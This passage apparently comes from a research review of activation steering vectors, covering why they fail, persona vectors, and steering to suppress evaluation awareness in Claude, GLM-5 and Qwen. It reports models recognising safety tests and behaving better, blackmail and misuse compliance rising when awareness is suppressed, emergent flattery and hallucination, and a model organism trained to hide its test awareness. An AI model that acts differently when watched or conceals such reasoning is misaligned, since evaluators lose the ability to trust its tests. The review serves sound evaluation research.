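separation = distance between the two average scores / standard deviation within each group

If the averages are 2 apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, and the groups barely overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a separation of 1, and they overlap a lot. Behaviours that did well on either measurement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

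Neither more data nor different prompts solved the problem. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different random samples were almost identical, so sampling noise could not explain the failures. Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of prompting the model when extracting the vectors, with and without instructions, worked examples and an appended answer. All seven raised the model's preference for the desired answer on average, and none was clearly best.

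Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that models represent non-linearly. This may explain poor agreement between the pairs, but the pairs may also differ in too many irrelevant ways, or the behaviour may take several forms that each have their own direction. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can first cluster the differences. If agreement is high within each cluster, a separate vector for each one may work. If it is low everywhere, the researcher can then write more closely matched pairs. The non-linear explanation becomes more likely if even those disagree.

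The evidence for both predictors comes from multiple-choice questions and one model from 2023. The separation measure accounts for the spread within each group, which may be why it did better than the simple gap in *What Can We Actually Steer?*. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a vector's reliability depends on how strongly its training activations separate.

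### When adding a vector reduces the concept

A vector that separates examples well can still steer the model in the wrong direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted.

They tested individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: accepting correction, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. They kept only the heads whose difference in means separated positive from negative examples with an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness. They steered each of these heads at more than 40 strengths and discarded the strengths that damaged the answers.

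The researchers found inverted vectors for every concept in every model. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the steering strength increased. It is unclear what share of heads behave this way, because they picked three vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, 45 in total.

A reversed effect on average is easier to fix than scattered failures on individual questions, since changing the vector's sign makes it useful. The difficulty is knowing when to do so. Adding a head's vector always raises that head's own score for the concept, whatever the model then writes. Torop and colleagues therefore looked at later heads that also detect the concept. Normal vectors mostly raised the scores in those heads, while inverted vectors mostly lowered them, as if the concept were absent from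 the text. For each later head, they computed

response = average change in the head's score / standard deviation of its ordinary scores

Suppose that adding a vector at strength 10 lowers a later head's score by 2 on average, and the head's ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 4. The response is −0.5 standard deviations, which gives a slope of −0.05 per unit of strength. The "spoof score" is the average of these slopes over all the later heads, and a negative value suggests an inverted vector.

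On 45 inverted and 45 normal vectors, the sign of the spoof score was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUROC was 0.91, and it rose to 0.99 for the 36 vectors with the clearest effects. The score is also quick to compute because the model only has to process questions. Processing them took 2 to 4 seconds per strength, while generating answers took 1.5 to 3 minutes.

The pattern in the later heads helps to identify inverted vectors, but Torop and colleagues don't claim that it causes the inversion. One possible cause is negative feedback. Some heads might respond to a concept by sending a signal that later layers use to suppress it, so raising that signal would weaken the concept. Similarly, a thermostat's reading is high when the room is warm, but raising the reading artificially switches off the heating and cools the room. Testing this explanation would require tracing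 what the later layers do with the heads' output.

The researchers then added the sign check to Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the attention heads that best detect a concept. Flipping every vector with a negative spoof score improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Without steering, Gemma gave truthful answers 71% of the time. The original method left that figure unchanged when steering toward truthfulness and raised it to 75% when steering away. With the sign check, steering toward truthfulness raised it to 82% and steering away lowered it to 65%.

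These results suggest that inverted vectors are common enough among the best detectors to matter. They also cast doubt on LAT's standard practice of choosing a reading vector's sign so that positive examples score higher. This sign is correct for detection by definition, but it may be wrong for steering. All of the inverted vectors came from single attention heads, so it is unclear how often vectors from the residual stream are inverted.

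### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when a steering vector has the intended effect, its direction may reveal little about how the model represents the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that many vectors have the same effect, and that behaviour alone can't identify one of them as the model's representation of the concept.

The argument starts from the fact that a small change to an activation has a nearly linear effect on the output:

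change in output ≈ steering strength × J × v

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation increases slightly. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −20) then has the same effect, although (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. If a direction has no effect on the output, adding any amount of it to a working vector gives another vector that works equally well.

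The proof depends on there being a direction that affects none of the output scores. The paper gives reasons to expect one in large models but doesn't prove that it exists. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation and more than 100,000 output scores, so every direction may well affect at least one score. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, and two vectors are fully equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt. A weaker version of the argument, that many directions have effects too small to notice, is easier to accept.

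The paper tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers added a random vector of length 1 to each steering vector, at right angles to it. They compared the strength of the trait in the model's answers using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and the researchers counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With 50 random directions per trait, the average stayed below 0.2 in seven of ten cases and reached 0.29 in the worst.

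This test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a steering vector has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 11 degrees, so we should expect similar behaviour. Random directions also tend to have little effect on any particular trait.

A second test compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. The two vectors had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d between their effects never exceeded 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions gave similar scores. This is consistent with the argument, since the vectors could share a small useful part and differ otherwise. But two vectors that barely change the trait would also give similar scores, so the comparison is informative only where both clearly outperform no steering.

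The experiment with seven kinds of extraction prompt is better evidence, because all seven had a positive effect on average. Braun and colleagues computed the vectors from the same questions, and the vectors were similarly effective, but some pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.07.

This matters to a researcher who wants to interpret the vector, but not to a developer who only wants a more honest model, because any vector that works will do. If two teams extract honesty vectors that point in different directions, they can't conclude that they have found two kinds of honesty. If an honesty vector resembles a politeness vector, the resemblance may lie in parts of the vectors that have no effect on behaviour. And showing that a vector makes answers more honest doesn't show that the model uses that direction to represent honesty. The paper concludes that researchers need to place structural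 constraints on the vector as well as test behaviour.

### When one direction doesn't fit every input

The same steering shift often has different effects on different inputs, whereas the linear picture of steering assumes that its effect is much the same on every input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for this variation.

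They begin with a single input and compare the model's current representation with one that would produce a fluent answer containing the concept. The difference between the two is the ideal change for that input, and they call it the axis. They treat this change as a sum of contributions from many concepts. For example, a change of (4, 0) might be the sum of (2, 1) from the target concept and (2, −1) from everything else the answer needs, with the second numbers cancelling out.

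A steering vector computed from many inputs will usually be slightly off the axis. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) are off by the same amount, each with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the axis. Under the hypothesis, (4, 1) brings out the target concept easily because its error points the same way as that concept's own contribution. The error in (4, −1) favours the other concepts, which can delay or suppress the target concept.

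For another input, the target concept might contribute (2, −1) and everything else (2, 1). The ideal change is still (4, 0), but now (4, −1) works better. This is why Gao and colleagues think outcomes for individual inputs are hard to predict. Researchers who know the axis can measure how far a vector misses it, but they can't tell from the axis which errors help and which harm.

The name comes from picturing the ideal change as the axis of a cylinder. The errors lie in a plane perpendicular to the axis, and the plane is divided into sectors that help or hinder the concept. The plane is a simplification, since real activations have thousands of dimensions. It keeps the perpendicular part of the target concept and the main perpendicular direction of the other concepts.

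Gao and colleagues also argue that steering can't always change one concept without affecting others because, as in superposition, a two-dimensional space can't contain three directions that are all at right angles to each other. This rules out perfectly independent control but not linear directions, and the cylindrical hypothesis itself assumes that each concept has a fixed linear direction.

Gao and colleagues report that they consistently found the predicted structure in experiments on 100 concepts with several models and steering methods. Part of that structure is guaranteed, because the sideways contributions must cancel whenever the total points along the axis. The informative prediction is that errors of the same size in different directions produce different outcomes for the same input. The hypothesis is hard to use in advance, because finding the axis requires a fluent answer that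 already contains the concept.

Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region, so a vector that works on prompts like those used to compute it provides only local evidence of linearity. A single direction for the whole activation space would also have to work when the prompts change substantially, as they did in the experiments with added instructions.

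To test whether geometry is the problem, a researcher can fit a more flexible edit to the same training data and check whether it works on the inputs where the vector failed. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did something similar for prompts and found that only an affine map came close to reproducing how the activations grouped together. If the flexible edit fails on the same inputs, the training pairs are the more likely cause.

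### What a refusal vector changes inside the network

The explanations so far concern the shape of the activations. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, instead traced which parts of the network respond to a steering vector for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They chose refusal because it is unusually easy to steer, so their findings may not apply to concepts that are harder to steer. They also studied only one steering layer in each model.

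They treated each network as a set of connections, each running from one module's output to a later module's input. To measure how much a connection matters, a researcher can run the model on the same text with and without steering, copy the value at that connection from one run into the other, and see how much the next-token prediction changes. Since the largest of these models had almost 200,000 connections, the researchers estimated the effects from gradients instead of testing each one. They averaged the estimates over the positions in an answer where the steered and unsteered models favoured different tokens.

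They then looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the vector's effect. It contained about 10% of the connections in Gemma (900 of 8,790), 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The connections outside the circuit reproduced almost none of the effect by themselves.

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared three kinds of vector: a difference in means, a vector trained with the language-modelling loss and one trained on preferences. These vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, while a random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10%. So the vectors point in quite different directions but change behaviour through nearly the same parts of the network.

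Cheng and colleagues next asked whether the vectors act mainly on a head's attention scores, which depend on its queries and keys, or on its values. The researchers steered the model while forcing one part of the network to behave as it would without steering. The average loss of steering performance over the three models was:

| Part held at its unsteered behaviour | Loss of steering performance, % |
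|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.83 |
| Values | 64.00 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on the values | 47.00 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on the small networks in each layer | 45.17 |

Steering therefore works mostly by changing the information that heads pass on, and hardly at all by changing where they attend. This may be partly because the researchers added the vector at every token, so the shift in the keys mostly cancels out. The good results from steering queries in *DISCO* suggest that attention scores can still be useful for steering.

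The researchers also calculated what each head does with the steering vector itself, by multiplying the vector by the head's value and output matrices. This gives the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, and only its scale depends on the text. They then listed the words that each result makes more likely. Gemma's vector trained with the language-modelling loss gave meaningless fragments when interpreted directly, but individual heads gave words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". One head gave words related to "forbidden" for all three kinds of vector. This supports the warning against interpreting a vector directly, because its meaning may only become visible after later modules have processed it. However, the researchers selected the clearest words from each head's top 20, so their lists look tidier than the full ones.

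At least one head worked against the rest. Its output made words related to harm less likely, and reversing the sign of that output brought them back. Cheng and colleagues suggest that superposition may be responsible, because a vector that represents a concept well in some heads may have to represent its opposite in others. A similar effect could contribute to the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found, though nobody has tested this.

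Finally, the researchers set entries of the vectors to zero and measured how much of the effect survived. When they kept the entries that contributed most to the behaviour, they could remove about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and still preserve most of the effect. Some of this reduction didn't require choosing entries by their contribution, since removing the smallest entries worked up to about 80% and removing entries at random worked up to about 40%. Beyond 80%, the choice of entries made a clear difference.

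The entries that survived in the three kinds of vector overlapped more than expected by chance. Vectors computed in different ways therefore seem to share a small set of important entries and differ mainly in the rest, as we would expect from the weaker version of the non-identifiability argument. Researchers comparing two vectors can first remove the entries that don't affect behaviour, so that the measured similarity depends less on them.

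## Use in auditing and training deployed models

Despite these problems, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, steers new models as part of its safety tests before release. Its researchers have also used steering vectors to control what a model learns during training, but they demonstrated this only on small open models.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to compute one:

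1. A researcher names the trait and describes it in plain language.
2. The pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, such as evil and harmless answers.
3. It subtracts the average activation on answers without the trait from the average on answers with it.
4. The researcher adds the vector to the model's activations and checks that the trait appears.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the resulting vector is an ordinary difference in means. Because nobody has to write the pairs, a researcher can in principle get a vector for any trait they can describe. But the vector depends on how the pipeline interprets the description. If it turns "evil" into the speech of a cartoon villain, for example, the vector may fail to detect a model that politely gives dangerous advice.

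The researchers studied Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, focusing on evil, flattery and hallucination. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information.

Developers can track a trait by scoring how far a model's activations lie along the vector for that trait. In one experiment, researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The score just before the model began its answer predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Developers can also compute the score during training to see whether a model is drifting towards a trait such as flattery, which training on human feedback can increase. However, a trait is easy to detect when the prompt openly encourages it, so this experiment doesn't show how small a drift the score can detect.

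### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Vectors* describes datasets that had this effect. One contained only wrong answers to maths questions, yet models trained on it became more evil, flattered users more and made up more information.

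"Persona Vectors" describes two ways to counter an unwanted trait that a model picks up from its training data. The first, subtracting the trait's vector after training, reversed the change in personality but also lowered the models' MMLU scores. The second, called preventative steering, adds the vector while the model trains on that data and removes it afterwards. The paper compares this to a vaccine.

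A simplified example shows why adding a vector during training can work. Suppose a model fits the bad data best when its evil score is 3 points higher than usual. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce those 3 points. If researchers add a vector that already supplies them, the weights no longer have to change in that direction. When the researchers remove the vector after training, the score falls back to about its original level. With a weaker vector that supplied only 2 points, training would still change the weights to produce the third.

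Anthropic reports that preventative steering kept the models' behaviour good with "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU scores. But earlier tests showed that a steered model can keep its MMLU score and still get worse in other ways. Developers also have to know which trait to guard against before training starts. If some useful lessons in the data lie along the same direction as the trait, the model might fail to learn those too.

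Persona vectors can also flag bad data before training. The researchers used each example's activations along a trait's vector to estimate how much training on that example would increase the trait. They applied this to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and randomly chosen examples. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on the lowest-scoring examples usually showed less. The pattern held even after another language model removed examples that openly displayed the trait.

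Some of the flagged examples would have been hard to spot by reading. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for flattery, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. Flagging examples this way may be the most practical use of persona vectors, because the developer only reads activations and can inspect a flagged conversation before deciding whether to drop it.

### Why evaluators suppress test recognition

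A safety test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than it otherwise would. Developers usually look for this evaluation awareness by having another language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include the rate of such remarks.

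Models can become more aware that they are being tested while mentioning it less often. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

Evaluators can use steering to test directly how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. They compute a vector from texts that describe a test and texts that describe real use, then put the model in a situation where it could misbehave, once normally and once with the vector pushing its activations away from "test". If the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, it should misbehave more often with the vector applied.

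However, the rate could also rise because the vector directly damages the model's safety training. If the rate stays the same, either awareness made no difference or the vector failed to suppress it. The experiment therefore needs control vectors and evidence that the vector reduced awareness.

### Results for Claude

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model had become more aware of tests during its later training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, researchers then steered the model with sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluation, and with vectors from pairs of sentences that introduced a scenario as fictional or as real. The steered model remarked less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it gave more misaligned answers.

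According to reading notes on *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a paper Hua co-wrote, the unsteered model gave no misaligned answers but mentioned being evaluated more than 80% of the time. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives a misalignment rate of 8% after steering. Different vectors produced contradictory results, according to the reading notes, so the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

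*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" when researchers used a steering vector to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, while most other measures changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than ordinary tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including by real users, in which case the vector removed a defence that also works outside tests.

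As thezvi points out, the second explanation should be testable. One way would be to steer the model on misuse requests that it shows no sign of taking for tests. If steering increased its cooperation by the same amount on these requests, the vector would probably be weakening its defences directly.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the same approach for a later model. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos's activations for awareness that the model hadn't put into words, then suppressed those representations and studied the effects.

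### How much unrelated vectors can do

The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large model with publicly available weights. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary by Smith labelled as AI-generated, describes the results. The test scenario gave the model a chance to commit blackmail. The researchers steered at every layer and used mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the steering hadn't badly damaged the model.

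The control vectors came from sentence pairs unrelated to tests, such as one about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many remarks about being in an evaluation.

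Evaluators can still use unrelated vectors as controls if they use many of them, although the summary concludes that these vectors are no longer valid as neutral controls. Suppose an awareness vector raises the blackmail rate from 10% to 40%. If twenty unrelated vectors of the same length give rates between 5% and 15%, the awareness vector has an effect that the unrelated ones don't. If they give rates from 0% to 60%, the awareness vector's 40% is within the range that unrelated vectors produce. An evaluator with only one control can't tell these two cases apart.

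A random vector is a much easier control to beat. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), such a vector changed judges' score for a behaviour by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, though this was a small check with one random seed.

Steering GLM-5 more strongly did not always move its behaviour further in the same direction. The institute's researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but they want more work before anyone relies on the results. Early tests suggest that evaluators could let the model know it is being tested but change what it believes the test is for, for example measuring capability rather than safety.

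### Whether the vector removes recognition

To test whether a vector suppresses evaluation awareness, a researcher needs to know when the model is aware. Donnelly and colleagues built a model that signals this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed nearly all remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning, though some remained on exam-style questions.

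They then tried to stop the model from treating prompts as tests. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and WildChat contains real users' conversations.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is deployed | Told it is not an evaluation | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
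| HarmBench | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The vector almost eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but on MMLU the model still produced it in nine answers out of ten. An evaluator who applied this vector to exam-style questions and saw no change in behaviour would have learned little, because the model still detected the test. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompts steer better than vectors, although the vector outperformed the prompt about deployment on all four sets. The most effective prompt directly addresses the rule that the model learned, and an ordinary model might not treat its claim as true.

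Contrast directions were also poor at detecting awareness. Four of them, including one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, predicted the sign with median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The best probe trained on the original model's reasoning reached 0.66. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.63. Anthropic had used the oracles, among other tools, to investigate Opus 4.6.

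This comparison may underrate the detectors. Donnelly and colleagues built them on the original Qwen model, and the extra training could have changed how the new model represents evaluation. The sign also mostly tracks exam-like formats. It correlates slightly negatively with the original model's remarks about why someone might be making a request, and those remarks matter more in safety tests.

An evaluator should also check the vector's sign on new prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* tests its vectors on a separate dataset, but plots how far each AUROC lies from 0.5 in either direction. An AUROC near 0, which means the vector ranks nearly every pair of prompts in the wrong order, therefore looks as good as one near 1. A researcher who subtracted a vector with the wrong sign could strengthen evaluation awareness instead of removing it.

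Another risk is that the model notices the steering and infers that it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts and named the concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. Although the models could detect steering, they became easier to steer. The result shows that models can learn to notice steering when trained to do so, but it does not establish that Claude notices it.

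### Tests where the right answer is known

The best evidence for suppressing evaluation awareness comes from models whose behaviour in deployment is known in advance. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints, optional labels for the kinds of data in a program, during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model behave during an evaluation as it would in deployment, which shows that suppression can reveal hidden behaviour. But the model had learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test, a much simpler cue than those a frontier model might pick up.

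The direction of the effect varies among ordinary open models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, while steering some other models towards awareness made them carry out more harmful tasks. Greater awareness also increased harmful compliance when the tasks were hypothetical, perhaps because a test makes the harm seem less real. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model behaves best when it thinks it is being tested.

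### Reading awareness without steering

Anthropic also looks for awareness without changing the activations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. An investigator based on Claude used these explanations to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. The investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model.

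In one long conversation, a simulated user had become dependent on the model, and the model handled this well. The conversation never mentioned grading, but the explanations described it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In other transcripts, the model apparently thought that someone was testing whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment.

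cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports later figures from the same kind of analysis. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is reasonable, since the Mythos 5.1 examples include both good and bad behaviour. Steering could provide an estimate if evaluators can solve the problem with controls.

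### Safeguards in running products

The uses of steering described so far are in research or testing before release. Anthropic describes different safeguards for its public models. Fable 5.1, for example, runs alongside classifiers that can end a conversation or hand it to a less capable model. When Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit with these safeguards on, the handovers made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the replacement model was less aligned.

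Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a second safeguard, in which Claude is asked to judge, right after it answers, whether the conversation may be harmful. The system has run since June 2026 and covers a large share of Claude's traffic. With Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags conversations for later review and doesn't block them.

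Neither safeguard adds a vector to the model's activations. Developers don't have to publish how their monitors work, so these examples can't show how common activation-based monitoring is in deployed products.

### From open models to frontier models

The published evidence for persona vectors comes from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to much larger models. Some of the basic findings probably do. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the ability of probes to detect evaluation awareness followed a power law in model size. But this result concerns what the activations contain, not how a model acts on that information or what happens when someone suppresses it.

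*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* argues that smaller models rely more on a prompt's format to recognise evaluations, and larger ones more on its context. A vector that works on a small model because it captures multiple-choice formatting would then be the wrong vector for a large one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, when given a chance to misbehave, most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested. Researchers studying how frontier models react to such situations may therefore find little comparable behaviour in open models.

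Outside researchers can't steer Claude themselves, but they can repeat the method on an open model, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GLM-5, and find weaknesses in the method. They can't check whether Anthropic chose a representative vector for Opus 4.6 or how many controls would have produced the same rise in misuse. To do so, they would need access to the model's activations, or Anthropic would need to publish much fuller results for each vector and steering strength.

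Evaluators without the access needed for steering can instead make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test transcripts that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real deployment data. This approach avoids the side effects of steering and works through an ordinary text interface, but the study still lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.
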